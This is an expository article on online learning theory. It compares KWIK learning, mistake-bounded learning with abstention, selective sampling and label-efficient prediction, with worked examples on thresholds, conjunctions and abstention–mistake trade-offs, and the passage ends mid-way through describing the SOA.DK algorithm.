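# Knows-what-it-knows learning, selective sampling and label-efficient online prediction

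## How does online learning work when the learner may say "I don't know"?

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that deals with cases arriving one at a time. A learner receives a case, gives an answer, finds out the right answer, and adjusts before the next case. *Online Learning*, a 2018 survey by Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues, uses spam filtering as its running example. The filter marks each incoming email as spam or not, and the true answer changes how it treats later mail. Batch learning, the older and more familiar kind, trains on a collection of cases gathered beforehand and then usually stops.

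A separate literature studies two changes to this routine. The learner may decline to answer, and correct answers may take effort to obtain, typically because a person has to supply them. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives fraud detection and medical diagnosis as motivation, because a wrong answer there has serious consequences and the system therefore passes doubtful cases to a human. Four frameworks cover most of this work: KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, mistake-bounded learning with abstention, selective sampling, and label-efficient prediction. Their shared vocabulary can obscure how differently they treat the learner.

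### The shared protocol

A round begins when the learner receives an input x. The learner can then predict a label for x. In some versions it can abstain (usually written ⊥), giving no prediction. In others it can query, asking for the correct label y, and it may query and predict in the same round. The learner then either sees y or doesn't.

Settings differ in when the learner sees the label y. Under full feedback, it sees y after every round. A KWIK learner sees y only when it abstains. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, study the reverse arrangement, in which the learner sees y only when it predicts and incurs a fixed loss when it abstains. In "apple tasting", which Helmbold and Panizza (1997) compare with their own model in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, the learner sees y only when it answers yes, much as a person finds out whether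 an apple is good only by biting into it.

The learner searches a fixed set of candidate rules, called the hypothesis class. In a small example from Zhang and Chaudhuri's paper, the inputs are the numbers 1 to 4, and rule hᵢ outputs yes for every number up to i and no for the rest.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | yes | no | no | no |
| h₂ | yes | yes | no | no |
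| h₃ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| h₄ | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Realizability is the assumption that the true rule belongs to the class, which here means that one of these four rules produces every label. The version space V is the set of rules consistent with every label seen so far. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which rules in V give different answers. At the start, V holds all four rules and the disagreement region is {2, 3, 4}. Input 1 is excluded because every rule answers yes on it. If the learner finds out that the label of 3 is yes, V shrinks to {h₃, h₄} and the disagreement region shrinks to {4}.

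### Where the inputs and labels come from

The meaning of a guarantee depends on how the inputs are chosen. Random inputs are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. An oblivious adversary may choose any inputs but must choose the whole sequence before the first round. An adaptive adversary chooses each input after seeing what the learner did in earlier rounds, which makes it the hardest of the three to handle.

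The classical standard for learning from random inputs is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The learner gets a batch of labeled examples and must then label fresh inputs from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate must be at most ε. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For the four rules it is 1. Input 3 can get either label, but no pair of inputs can get all four combinations, because no rule answers no to a smaller number and yes to a larger one. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, a classical theorem restated in *Learning with Simulators* (2026). If the class has VC dimension d and contains the true rule, PAC learning needs at most on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, according to *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive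 Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

In mistake-bound learning, inputs are chosen by an adversary rather than drawn from a distribution. The learner must predict on every round, and the guarantee is a cap on its wrong predictions, however long the sequence runs. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the smallest cap that a deterministic learner can guarantee when the true rule is in the class. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives the value for a chain of c threshold rules as log₂ c, rounded down. For the four rules it is 2, which can be checked by hand. The adversary presents 3, on which the rules split two against two, and declares the learner's answer wrong. The two surviving rules differ on one remaining input (2 or 4), where the adversary forces a second mistake in the same way.

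If we replace the four numbers with all the points between 0 and 1, and allow a threshold rule for every cut point, the VC dimension is still 1. But Daga and Ramu note that the Littlestone dimension is infinite, since there is always another point between the last yes and the first no, and the adversary can keep splitting the gap. *Learning with Simulators* records that when the Littlestone dimension is infinite, an adversary can force any learner to make about T/2 errors in T rounds, which is what coin flipping would achieve.

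Letting the learner abstain recovers part of this loss. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream of random inputs to which an adversary may add any number of its own. All labels are correct, but the learner doesn't know which inputs are genuine. Its mistakes count on every input, while its abstentions count only on genuine ones. If the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs, it can keep its mistakes to order d log T with at most two counted abstentions in expectation. If it doesn't, and the adversary is oblivious, it can keep both mistakes and counted abstentions to about √(dT), and in the worst case no learner can improve on that tradeoff by more than a constant factor. Both results require only finite VC dimension, so they cover thresholds on a line, which a learner that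 must always answer cannot learn when an adversary chooses the inputs.

Labels need assumptions too. Under realizability a rule in the class fixes each label, and it makes sense to count mistakes because some rule makes none. With noisy labels every rule errs, so researchers count regret instead: the learner's total loss minus that of the reference rule it competes with. In Hoi and colleagues' notation,

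R_T = Σₜ ℓₜ(wₜ) − min_w Σₜ ℓₜ(w),

where wₜ is the learner's rule on round t, ℓₜ is the loss on that round, and the minimum picks the best single rule in hindsight. If R_T grows more slowly than T, the average gap per round goes to zero. Suppose the label of some input is yes with probability 0.8. The best possible rule answers yes and is wrong one time in five, and regret doesn't charge the learner for those errors.

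### Four frameworks side by side

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced KWIK learning, in which the learner either predicts or abstains by saying "I don't know". An adversarial environment picks the true rule and then the inputs. A run fails if any prediction is more than ε from the truth. The probability of failure must stay below δ, and the number of abstentions below a limit B(ε, δ), called the KWIK bound. The learner gets a label, possibly a noisy one, only when it abstains. Li and colleagues wanted a guarantee that makes no assumption about the input distribution because they had reinforcement learning in mind, where a learner's behavior affects which inputs it sees next.

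Zhang and Chaudhuri's version of mistake-bounded learning with abstention relaxes the ban on errors. The learner may make up to k mistakes, its mistakes and abstentions together may not exceed m, and it sees the label after every round. They describe the case k = 0 as exactly the KWIK model, although KWIK reveals the label only after an abstention. The two are equivalent when labels are noise-free, because a learner that may never err predicts only where the whole version space agrees, and there it can already work out the label. When k is at least 1, the learner needs to see the labels after its predictions to know how many mistakes it has left.

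In selective sampling, as Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2012) formulate it in *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers*, the learner predicts on every round and then decides whether to request the correct label. Each request adds one to its query count. An error counts even if the learner queries on that round, so a query can help only with later predictions. An adaptive adversary may choose the inputs, but the label for input x is yes with probability (1 + u·x)/2, where u is a fixed vector unknown to the learner. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states the goal for this kind of learner as regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, with a number of queries that grows only like log T.

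Selective sampling is also possible under weaker assumptions, but with weaker guarantees. *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni, 2006) assumes nothing about how inputs or labels arise, except that the source fixes each example before the learner randomly decides whether to query its label. The paper bounds the expected number of mistakes, including those on rounds where the learner never sees the label. But as Dekel and colleagues point out, it does not bound how often the learner queries.

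Label-efficient prediction grew out of prediction with expert advice, where an expert is a fixed prediction rule whose advice the learner may follow. Helmbold and Panizza give the learner N experts, at least one of them perfect, and let it request the label at the end of any round. They count both "total error", the number of wrong predictions, and "mistakes", the wrong predictions on rounds when the learner did not ask. Counting only mistakes suits a learner that can wait for the requested label before acting. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, drop the perfect expert, limit the queries, and find matching upper and lower bounds on the regret. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) reports that this regret is of order T/√q with q queries in T rounds. Leaving constants aside, the regret over 10,000 rounds is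 about 1,000 with 100 queries and about 200 with 2,500 queries.

Papers use the names "selective sampling" and "label-efficient prediction" inconsistently. Helmbold and Panizza distinguished their label-efficient model from the selective sampling of the time, which drew inputs at random and judged the learner on how well its final rule generalized. About 25 years later, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) treats the two names as synonyms. The table lists them separately, with Dekel and colleagues' version under selective sampling and the 2005 regret version under label-efficient prediction.

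| | KWIK | Mistake-bounded with abstention | Selective sampling | Label-efficient prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner sees the label | only when it abstains | after every round | only when it queries | only when it queries |
| What counts against it | abstentions; one error fails the run | mistakes and abstentions | errors on all rounds, queried or not; queries | errors on all rounds; queries, up to a cap |
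| Inputs | any, from an adversary | any, from an adversary | any, from an adaptive adversary | any sequence |
| Labels | from a rule in the class, sometimes with noise | from a rule in the class (one variant allows a few exceptions) | random, with probabilities from a model in the class | any sequence |
| Form of guarantee | with probability 1 − δ, no errors and at most B(ε, δ) abstentions | at most k mistakes, and at most m mistakes and abstentions together | with high probability, limits on both regret and queries | regret of order T/√q with q queries |

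### Three rounds with four rules

Suppose h₄ is the true rule, so every label is yes, and the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, in that order. When a learner has to guess, it follows the majority of the rules in its version space and answers no if there is a tie.

The KWIK learner abstains on 2, because h₁ disagrees with the others. The label is yes, so it drops h₁. It also abstains on 3, where h₂ disagrees, and on 4, where h₃ does. In total it abstains three times and makes no errors. This order is the worst possible for the learner, because each label removes only one rule.

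If the learner may instead make one mistake and sees the label every round, it answers yes to 2 and yes to 3. Both answers are correct, and the labels rule out h₁ and h₂. The two remaining rules disagree on 4, so the learner can either guess, which may use up its one mistake, or abstain. It finishes with at most one mistake or one abstention, while the KWIK learner abstained three times.

Suppose a selective sampler's rule is to query the label on the first and last rounds. On 2, it predicts yes, queries the label, and drops h₁. On 3, it correctly predicts yes but doesn't query, so h₂ remains. On 4, it follows the majority, h₂ and h₃, and predicts no. It then queries, sees that the label is yes, and is left with h₄. It has made two queries and one error, and the error counts even though the learner queried on that round.

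A label-efficient learner with a single query treats the four rules as experts. It predicts yes on 2 without querying the label. On 3 the vote is tied, so it predicts no and uses its query, which removes h₁ and h₂. On 4 the vote is tied again. It predicts no, which is wrong, but it has no query left, so the error goes undetected. Helmbold and Panizza would count one mistake and a total error of two, and the regret against h₄ is two.

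### From labels to a demonstrator's actions

All of this carries over to a learner that imitates a person, called the demonstrator. The input is the learner's current situation, and the label is the action the demonstrator would take there. When the learner defers, it abstains and lets the demonstrator act, which also reveals the label. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) makes this connection explicit. Its learner chooses an action in each of a series of situations, receives no reward signal, and may ask for the demonstrator's action, which can be noisy. The learner's actions also help determine the situations that follow, so the sequence of inputs is not fixed in advance.

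Cortes and colleagues give a self-driving car that returns control to the driver as an example of their model, in which a learner that abstains does not see the label. But if the car records what the driver does next, KWIK feedback describes it better, because the recorded action is the label. An imitation learner that acts first and asks for the correct action afterwards is a selective sampler, and its errors on queried rounds should count because it has already taken the wrong action. If it waits for the answer before acting, it is fairer to use Helmbold and Panizza's lenient tally, which leaves those errors out.

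Full feedback is rarely available in imitation learning. When the imitator acts alone, the demonstrator does nothing, so the imitator has no label to compare its action with. An imitator that is allowed k mistakes therefore can't tell how many it has left, unless it asks about actions it has already taken or the consequences reveal its mistakes.

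## How does a KWIK learner avoid every mistake, and what does that cost?

A KWIK learner is allowed no mistakes, so it answers only when the labels it has already seen settle the answer, and otherwise it abstains. The idea is older than the name. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, trace it to work from 1988 that called it "reliable learning", a term that *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) still applies to KWIK. The learner's usefulness depends on how soon it stops abstaining. A handful of labels is enough for some classes of rules, but others that look just as simple may require more labels than anyone could supply.

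### The definition

Li and colleagues' accuracy requirement is |ŷ − h*(x)| ≤ ε for every prediction ŷ, where h* is the true rule and x is the input. The adversarial environment picks both h* and x. The learner and the environment know the hypothesis class H, ε and δ in advance. When the learner abstains, it sees h*(x) if labels have no noise, and otherwise a random value whose mean is h*(x). All the predictions in a run must meet the accuracy requirement with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of abstentions may never exceed B(ε, δ). Ideally, B grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe the size of H, such as the number of variables. A run can last any number of rounds, so once the learner has used up its abstentions, it must predict accurately in every later round.

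The limit on abstentions should hold even if the true rule lies outside H, although the predictions need not be accurate in that case. So a learner with the wrong hypothesis class eventually stops abstaining and may then answer wrongly.

ε and δ matter mainly when observations are noisy, because the learner then needs repeated observations before its estimates are reliable. Without noise, the algorithms described below are exactly right whenever they answer, so both can be zero.

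### Known and unknown in reinforcement learning

The KWIK definition came out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to behave from the results of its own actions. Rmax, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, separately estimates the probability of each next state for every state and action. An estimate counts as known once the agent has enough observations for a standard statistical bound to guarantee its accuracy, and as unknown until then. Rmax steers the agent toward the unknown states, which puts a polynomial limit on the number of steps at which the agent behaves noticeably worse than optimally. Li and colleagues saw the same division into known and unknown in several other algorithms with similar guarantees. KWIK isolates the part they share, a predictor that is accurate whenever it answers and that declines to answer only a limited number of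 times.

A route-finding problem from their paper shows why an ordinary predictor isn't enough. An agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal and can take any of three paths. Every edge has a known vector of three numbers, and the cost of crossing it is the dot product of that vector with a weight vector w, which is the same for all edges. The agent doesn't know that w = [1, 2, 0], but it learns an edge's cost by crossing it. It tries to minimize the number of trips on which it doesn't take the lowest-cost path. All three paths include four edges with the vector [1, 1, 1] and differ in their other edges.

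| Path | Remaining edges | True cost | Cost if w were [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

The agent starts with the middle path, which has the fewest edges. It learns that a [1, 1, 1] edge costs 3 and the [1, 0, 0] edge costs 1. An agent that fits a weight vector to these data may well settle on [1, 1, 1], which fits both observations exactly. It then estimates the costs in the last column and takes the middle path again. Because it never tries another path, it never sees data that would correct its estimates, and it keeps taking a path that costs 13 when another costs 12.

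A KWIK learner works out which costs the data already determine. An edge with the vector [0, 1, 1] must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever w is, because [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0]. An edge with the vector [0, 0, 0] must be free. The bottom path therefore costs 14, and the agent can rule it out without trying it. But no combination of the two observed vectors gives [0, 0, 1], so the learner abstains on the edges found only on the top path. The agent provisionally treats these edges as free, so it tries the top path on the second trip and finds that they are free. It now has three independent vectors and can calculate the cost of any edge.

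The same method works for any linear function of d variables. The learner answers when the new input is a linear combination of inputs it has labels for, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention adds a vector that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, and a d-dimensional space contains at most d such vectors, so the KWIK bound is d.

The planner chose to treat the unknown edge as free. The KWIK learner reported only that the edge's cost was unknown. An imitator could respond to the same report in the opposite way, by deferring to its demonstrator.

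### Algorithms for labels without noise

The simplest KWIK learner memorizes labels. It abstains the first time an input appears, stores the label, and repeats that label whenever the input comes back. Its KWIK bound is |X|, the number of possible inputs. It works for any class but never generalizes from one input to another.

Enumeration instead uses the hypothesis class, predicting only when all hypotheses in the version space agree. The KWIK learner used this method on the four threshold rules. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, because two that disagree can't both be right, so the KWIK bound is |H| − 1.

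Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bar that has n regular patrons. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner sees who is in the bar each night and wants to predict whether a fight will break out. An owner who memorizes may have to see all 2ⁿ possible groups. But there are only n(n − 1) ways to assign the two roles, so an owner who enumerates them abstains at most that many times (strictly, one fewer, since the last remaining assignment needs no checking). With ten patrons, the two bounds are 1,024 and 90.

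Suppose four of the ten are in the bar on the first night and a fight breaks out. The instigator must be one of those four and the peacemaker one of the six who stayed away, which leaves 24 of the 90 assignments. If none of the four come the next night, there will be no fight under any of the 24 assignments, so the owner can safely predict that without having identified the instigator or the peacemaker.

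When labels have no noise and no error is permissible, no learner can do better than enumeration. If two surviving hypotheses disagree, either could be true, so the learner must abstain even if only one hypothesis in a million differs from the rest. Learners that may err can be less strict. Blanchard and colleagues' learner for a known input distribution abstains only if more than three quarters of its uncertainty, on their measure, would remain whichever label is correct. The practical weakness of enumeration is computation, because the learner has to check every surviving hypothesis on every input.

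An infinite class can have a small KWIK bound. Suppose the true rule gives the distance from each input, a point in the plane, to some hidden point c. The learner abstains on (0, 0) and sees the label 5, then abstains on (6, 0) and sees 5 again. Now c must be either (3, 4) or (3, −4). Any point on the horizontal axis is equally far from both, so if the next input is (3, 0), the learner correctly answers 4. On (0, 4) the two candidates give different distances, and the learner abstains for a third and last time. The KWIK bound is 3 in the plane and d + 1 in d dimensions. If an adversary kept sending points on the horizontal axis, the learner would be right every time but never find out where c is.

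KWIK learners can also be combined into larger ones. If the designer isn't sure which of k classes contains the true rule, a union learner can run a KWIK learner for each class side by side. It abstains if any of them abstains or if two of them disagree, and it discards any learner whose prediction turns out to be wrong. If the learners' bounds are B₁ to B_k, the combined bound is their sum plus k − 1, because each disagreement eliminates at least one learner and disagreements are impossible once only one is left.

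In Li and colleagues' example, the rule is either the distance |x − c| from x to an unknown point c or a linear function of x. Each class has a KWIK bound of 2. The first two labels are 2 for input 2 and 4 for input 8, which give c = 4 for the distance learner and x/3 + 4/3 for the linear learner. For input 1, the two learners predict 3 and 5/3. Because the predictions differ, the union learner abstains, sees that the label is 3, and drops the linear learner. It has now abstained three times, and its bound allows five.

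Bounds also add up when different learners handle separate parts of the input space, as in Rmax, which has a separate estimator for every transition probability. The same is true when each learner supplies one component of a longer output, in which case the combined learner abstains whenever any of them does.

### Guessing can be exponentially cheaper

Any KWIK learner for noise-free labels becomes a mistake-bounded learner if it guesses wherever it would have abstained. Only those guesses can be wrong, so the mistake bound is no larger than the KWIK bound. For linear functions of d variables, guessing doesn't improve the worst case. The label of a vector linearly independent of the earlier ones could be any number, so an adversary can declare every guess wrong and force d mistakes.

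With yes-or-no labels, the two bounds can differ greatly. Sayedi and colleagues give an extreme example in which the inputs are strings of n bits and the true rule says yes to exactly one of them. A learner that guesses no until it is corrected makes at most one mistake, because the correction reveals the rule. A KWIK learner can't say no to a new string until it has seen the yes string, because the new string might be it. It may therefore have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is 1,048,575 times for 20 bits. Accepting a small probability of failure δ would avoid only a small share of these abstentions.

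Conjunctions, which may seem less contrived than a rule of this kind, have the same problem. Suppose a clerk approves an application only if certain boxes are ticked, and the learner doesn't know which ones. A guesser can start by assuming that all n boxes are required and reject every form that falls short. When the clerk approves one of those forms, the guesser removes the boxes left empty on it from its list of required boxes. Every mistake removes at least one box, so the guesser makes at most n mistakes. If the clerk's rule may also require some boxes to be empty, there are 2n possible conditions. The first approved form removes n of them and each later mistake removes at least one more, which gives the bound of n + 1 mistakes that Li and colleagues state.

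They put the number of times a KWIK learner must abstain when learning conjunctions on the order of 2^(n/2). To see why, take a form with four boxes, pair 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and consider only the four rules that require exactly one box from each pair. An adversary can send four forms, each with one box ticked in each pair.

| Boxes ticked | Rule: 1 and 3 | Rule: 1 and 4 | Rule: 2 and 3 | Rule: 2 and 4 |
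|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | approve | reject | reject | reject |
| 1 and 4 | reject | approve | reject | reject |
| 2 and 3 | reject | reject | approve | reject |
| 2 and 4 | reject | reject | reject | approve |

Each form satisfies exactly one of the four rules, so each time the clerk rejects a form, the learner eliminates only one of them. It has to abstain three times before one rule is left. With n boxes there are n/2 pairs and 2^(n/2) such rules, so the adversary can force at least 2^(n/2) − 1 abstentions. The other conjunctions in the class don't help the learner, since extra hypotheses can only add disagreement. For 20 boxes, the bound is 1,023 abstentions, compared with at most 20 mistakes for the guesser. For 60 boxes, it is more than a billion abstentions, compared with at most 60 mistakes.

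The pairing argument understates how many times the learner may have to say "I don't know". Suppose every form has exactly ten of its 20 boxes ticked, and a rule can require any ten boxes, paired or not. Each form still satisfies exactly one rule, but there are now 184,756 possible rules. If rules can also require boxes to be empty, a conjunction that mentions all n boxes fits only one form, and the worst case is again 2ⁿ − 1 "I don't know" answers.

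The learner learns a lot from an approval, because it can conclude that none of the empty boxes on the form is required. From a rejection it learns only that at least one required box was empty. The guesser predicts rejection whenever it is unsure, so it makes mistakes only on approvals, where the label is informative. The KWIK learner may need a label for each rejection.

Thresholds show the same gap. With n threshold rules in a chain, the halving algorithm predicts by majority vote among the remaining rules and discards the ones that were wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining rules, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ n mistakes. But if the inputs come in order from one end, each label removes only one rule and a KWIK learner abstains n − 1 times, just as it abstained three times with four rules. For 1,000 rules, that is at most 9 mistakes compared with 999 abstentions.

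Sayedi and colleagues show that enumeration's bound of |H| − 1 can't be improved if, for every set of two or more surviving rules, there is an input on which exactly one rule's prediction differs from the rest. Thresholds satisfy this condition. If the learner could choose its own inputs, it would start in the middle of the chain and need only ten labels to find the right rule among 1,000. It can need as many as 999 because it can't choose them.

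### Mistake bounds and random inputs

A mistake-bounded learner can in turn produce a PAC learner, which learns from random labeled examples. Suppose the mistake-bounded learner makes at most M mistakes. It can keep each rule until that rule errs, so it uses at most M + 1 rules. We feed it random examples and stop when one rule has been right s times in a row. A rule with an error rate above ε is right on s examples in a row with probability at most (1 − ε)^s. If s is at least (1/ε) ln((M + 1)/δ), the chance of stopping on such a rule is at most δ. With M = 10 and both ε and δ at 0.05, a rule has to be right 108 times in a row, and the procedure needs at most 1,188 examples.

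The conversion doesn't work in reverse, as thresholds on an interval show. A PAC learner can answer yes up to the largest example it has seen labeled yes, so it errs only between that example and the true cut. Its error rate exceeds ε only if all m examples miss the stretch just below the cut that holds a share ε of the probability. This happens with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most δ once m reaches (1/ε) ln(1/δ). About 300 examples therefore give an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Against an adversary, the same class has no finite mistake bound because its Littlestone dimension is infinite, so it has no finite KWIK bound either.

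This gap is statistical, so it would exist even for a learner with unlimited computing power, but it depends on infinitely precise inputs. If the cut point is an n-bit number, there are only 2ⁿ rules, and the halving algorithm makes at most n mistakes. Blum (1994), in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, notes more generally that when inputs are n-bit strings and computing power is unlimited, any class learnable from polynomially many random examples also has a polynomial mistake bound. A class with VC dimension d contains at most about 2^(nd) rules on such inputs, so halving makes at most about nd mistakes. Finite precision doesn't help the KWIK learner in the same way, because it may still have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times on n-bit thresholds.

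But halving has to evaluate every rule in the class, which can take a lot of computation. Blum proved that the two models are not equivalent when the learner must run in polynomial time, provided one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and much of cryptography assumes they exist.

His proof builds a class of rules from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random string into one twice as long that no efficient test can tell from random. A secret string sits at the top of a binary tree. The generator doubles its length, and the left half goes to the left child and the right half to the right child. This repeats down to an exponentially long row of leaves, and each leaf's label is the last bit of its string. The learner sees a leaf's position and, wherever the path down to that leaf turns left, the string at the right-hand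 child that the path passes by. From these it can compute the string and label of any leaf further to the right, however distant, but it can't efficiently compute the label of the leaf itself or of any leaf to its left.

This is easy when the inputs are random. The learner collects m examples and keeps the leftmost. On average, about m/(m + 1) of the probability lies to the right of that example, where the learner can compute every label. With 99 examples, that is about 99%. But an adversary can present the leaves from right to left, so that each new leaf is to the left of all the earlier ones. Its label then looks random to the learner, which is wrong nearly half the time. Letting the learner request labels for inputs of its own choosing doesn't help, because to ask about a leaf further left it would have to write down the strings that go with that leaf, which it can't compute.

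Blum called the class "very non-natural". Every natural class that researchers then knew how to learn efficiently from random examples also had an efficient mistake-bounded learner. His result shows that no general conversion exists if the cryptographic assumption holds, but it gives little reason to expect this problem with the rules people actually follow. The gap between mistake-bounded and KWIK learning is more worrying in practice because it arises even with checklists and cutoffs.

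### What an imitator can certify

An imitator that takes over from the clerk with the 20-box form will wrongly reject at most 20 applications, however many it handles, if it guesses and is told about its errors. Its approvals are always right because its list never loses a box that the clerk requires. But when it rejects a form, it often can't tell whether the rejection is a mistake. To be certain that a rejection is right, it would have to rule out every conjunction that approves the form, which can take exponentially many labels.

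A mistake bound limits how many errors occur but not when they occur, so a good record doesn't rule out a later mistake. For example, if a rule labels only one 40-bit string "yes", an imitator that always answers "no" may be right a million times in a row and still make its one mistake later. After those million answers, it has checked only about one in a million of the possible strings.

A large KWIK bound can also be useless in practice. An imitator that handles ten cases a day for 20 years sees 73,000 cases. If its KWIK bound is a million, it may defer on every one of them, leaving the demonstrator to decide them all. The bound is a worst-case count, and a real stream of applications might cause far fewer deferrals. If most applicants fill in the form properly, approvals come early and quickly shorten the list of boxes that might be required. The KWIK bound doesn't reflect this, because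 it has to hold for any sequence of inputs.

So the choice between guessing and certifying depends partly on how much harm an error does. If a rejected applicant can appeal, 20 wrong rejections are probably preferable to thousands of referrals to the clerk. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an article on predicting people's answers to questions, considers situations where one wrong prediction could be catastrophic. It discusses a KWIK learner that predicts when all the hypotheses with a good record agree to within ε, and otherwise asks the human. But according to the article, KWIK-learnability is hard to show for anything more complicated than a small finite set of hypotheses or a class of linear predictors. This is a serious limitation for imitation, since a person's behavior rarely fits either description. Li and colleagues likewise had no general measure for the KWIK bound of an arbitrary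 class, and worked through examples instead.

Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011) looked for a compromise in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*. They started with a method that used mistake-bound learners to learn from a teacher's demonstrations, replaced those learners with ones that combine the KWIK and mistake-bound protocols, and had the student tell the teacher how well it expected to do.

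## How many abstentions does a small allowance of mistakes save?

Sayedi and colleagues studied learners that fall between the KWIK model, which forbids mistakes, and the mistake-bound model, which forbids abstentions. Their learner may make at most k mistakes, however long the sequence is, and tries to abstain as rarely as possible. It sees every label, and k = 0 is the noise-free KWIK case. Once k reaches log₂|H|, where |H| is the number of hypotheses, the learner never has to abstain, because it can always predict with the majority of the hypotheses consistent with the labels so far.

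### The egg-dropping argument

Enumeration abstains if even one surviving hypothesis disagrees with the rest, and the label may then eliminate only that one. A learner that is allowed a mistake can ignore small minorities. With 1,000 hypotheses and one allowed mistake, for example, it predicts with the majority if fewer than √1,000 hypotheses (31 or fewer) are in the minority on an input, and abstains otherwise.

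Every abstention eliminates at least 32 hypotheses, whatever the label is, so the learner abstains at most 31 times before its mistake. The mistake eliminates the whole majority and leaves at most 31 hypotheses. The learner switches to enumeration and abstains at most 30 more times. The same reasoning gives a bound of 2√|H| abstentions for any finite class, which is about 63 for 1,000 hypotheses, compared with 999 when no mistakes are allowed.

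Sayedi and colleagues link this to a well-known puzzle in which a person with two identical eggs wants to find the highest floor of a tall building from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, the person must go up one floor at a time, because the testing ends when it breaks. With two, the person can drop the first from every 32nd floor until it breaks, then test the 31 floors in between with the second, going up one at a time. An egg that survives is like an abstention, which rules out a large block of candidates. The first breakage is like the mistake, which leaves only a small block. A learner allowed k mistakes has k + 1 eggs, because the last egg does the same slow search as enumeration.

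Equal blocks are slightly wasteful, because a late breakage takes more drops in total than an early one. The learner does better with a limit on the minority that starts at 44 and falls by one after each abstention. A later mistake then leaves fewer hypotheses to enumerate, and mistakes and abstentions together never exceed 44. This refinement lowers the general bound for one mistake to about √(2|H|).

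With two mistakes allowed, the learner first ignores minorities of up to 100. It abstains at most ten times before a mistake cuts the class to at most 100 hypotheses. It then ignores minorities of up to ten and abstains at most ten more times before a second mistake leaves at most ten hypotheses for enumeration, for a total of about 30 abstentions. The first permitted mistake therefore saves more than 900 abstentions in this example, and the second saves about 33. For general k, the first limit is |H|^(k/(k+1)), and each of the k + 1 stages contributes at most |H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions, so the bound is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

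This algorithm has to count the hypotheses on each side of every input, which is infeasible for a form with 60 boxes and 2⁶⁰ possible rules. Sayedi and colleagues found a fast alternative for disjunctions, rules that answer yes if any of certain conditions holds. It also works for the clerk who approves a form only if certain boxes are ticked, because that clerk rejects a form if any required box is empty. The learner sorts the boxes into required, optional and undecided. It predicts rejection if a required box is empty and approval if all the empty boxes are optional. Otherwise, at least one undecided box is empty. If exactly one is empty, the learner abstains, and the clerk's decision settles whether that box is required. If two or more are empty, it predicts rejection, and if the clerk approves the form instead, all of those boxes must be optional.

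Each abstention therefore settles one box, and each mistake settles at least two. With 20 boxes, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, and at most 20 mistakes and abstentions combined. The pure guesser could make 20 mistakes, and the KWIK learner could abstain more than a thousand times. A more elaborate version of the learner makes at most six mistakes but up to 30 abstentions. Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013), in *Learning Disjunctions*, later found a near-optimal trade-off for this class.

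### The best possible trade for a given class

The bound (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) depends only on the size of the class, but some classes are much easier than others of the same size. Zhang and Chaudhuri worked out the exact value for each class, called the extended Littlestone dimension, or ELdim(H, k). It is the smallest total number of mistakes and abstentions that a deterministic learner can guarantee while making at most k mistakes.

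A tree represents the adversary's strategy. Each branching point is an input, with one branch for yes and one for no, and each leaf is a hypothesis consistent with all the labels on the path to it. If the learner predicts, the adversary declares the prediction wrong and follows a solid edge to the opposite label. Both branches have a solid edge, since the learner may predict either label. If the learner abstains, the adversary follows a dashed edge, which only one of the two branches has. Every step down the tree is therefore a mistake or an abstention by the learner. ELdim(H, k) is the largest m for which the adversary can build a tree where every path with at most k solid edges has at least m steps.

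For the four threshold rules h₁ to h₄, ELdim is 3 when k = 0 and 2 when k = 1. The value at k = 0 matches the KWIK learner's three abstentions.

For a finite class with at least two hypotheses and k ≥ 1, the value follows from smaller cases:

ELdim(V, k) = 1 + max over x and y of min{ELdim(V with x labeled y, k − 1), ELdim(V with x labeled the opposite way, k)}.

The 1 counts the current round. The adversary picks an input x on which hypotheses in V disagree, and the label y it would reveal after a wrong prediction. The learner then errs or abstains, whichever gives the smaller value, and only erring uses up one of the allowed mistakes.

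The optimal algorithm, SOA.DK, applies this reasoning to whatever input arrives:

1. If all hypotheses in the version space agree, predict their common answer.
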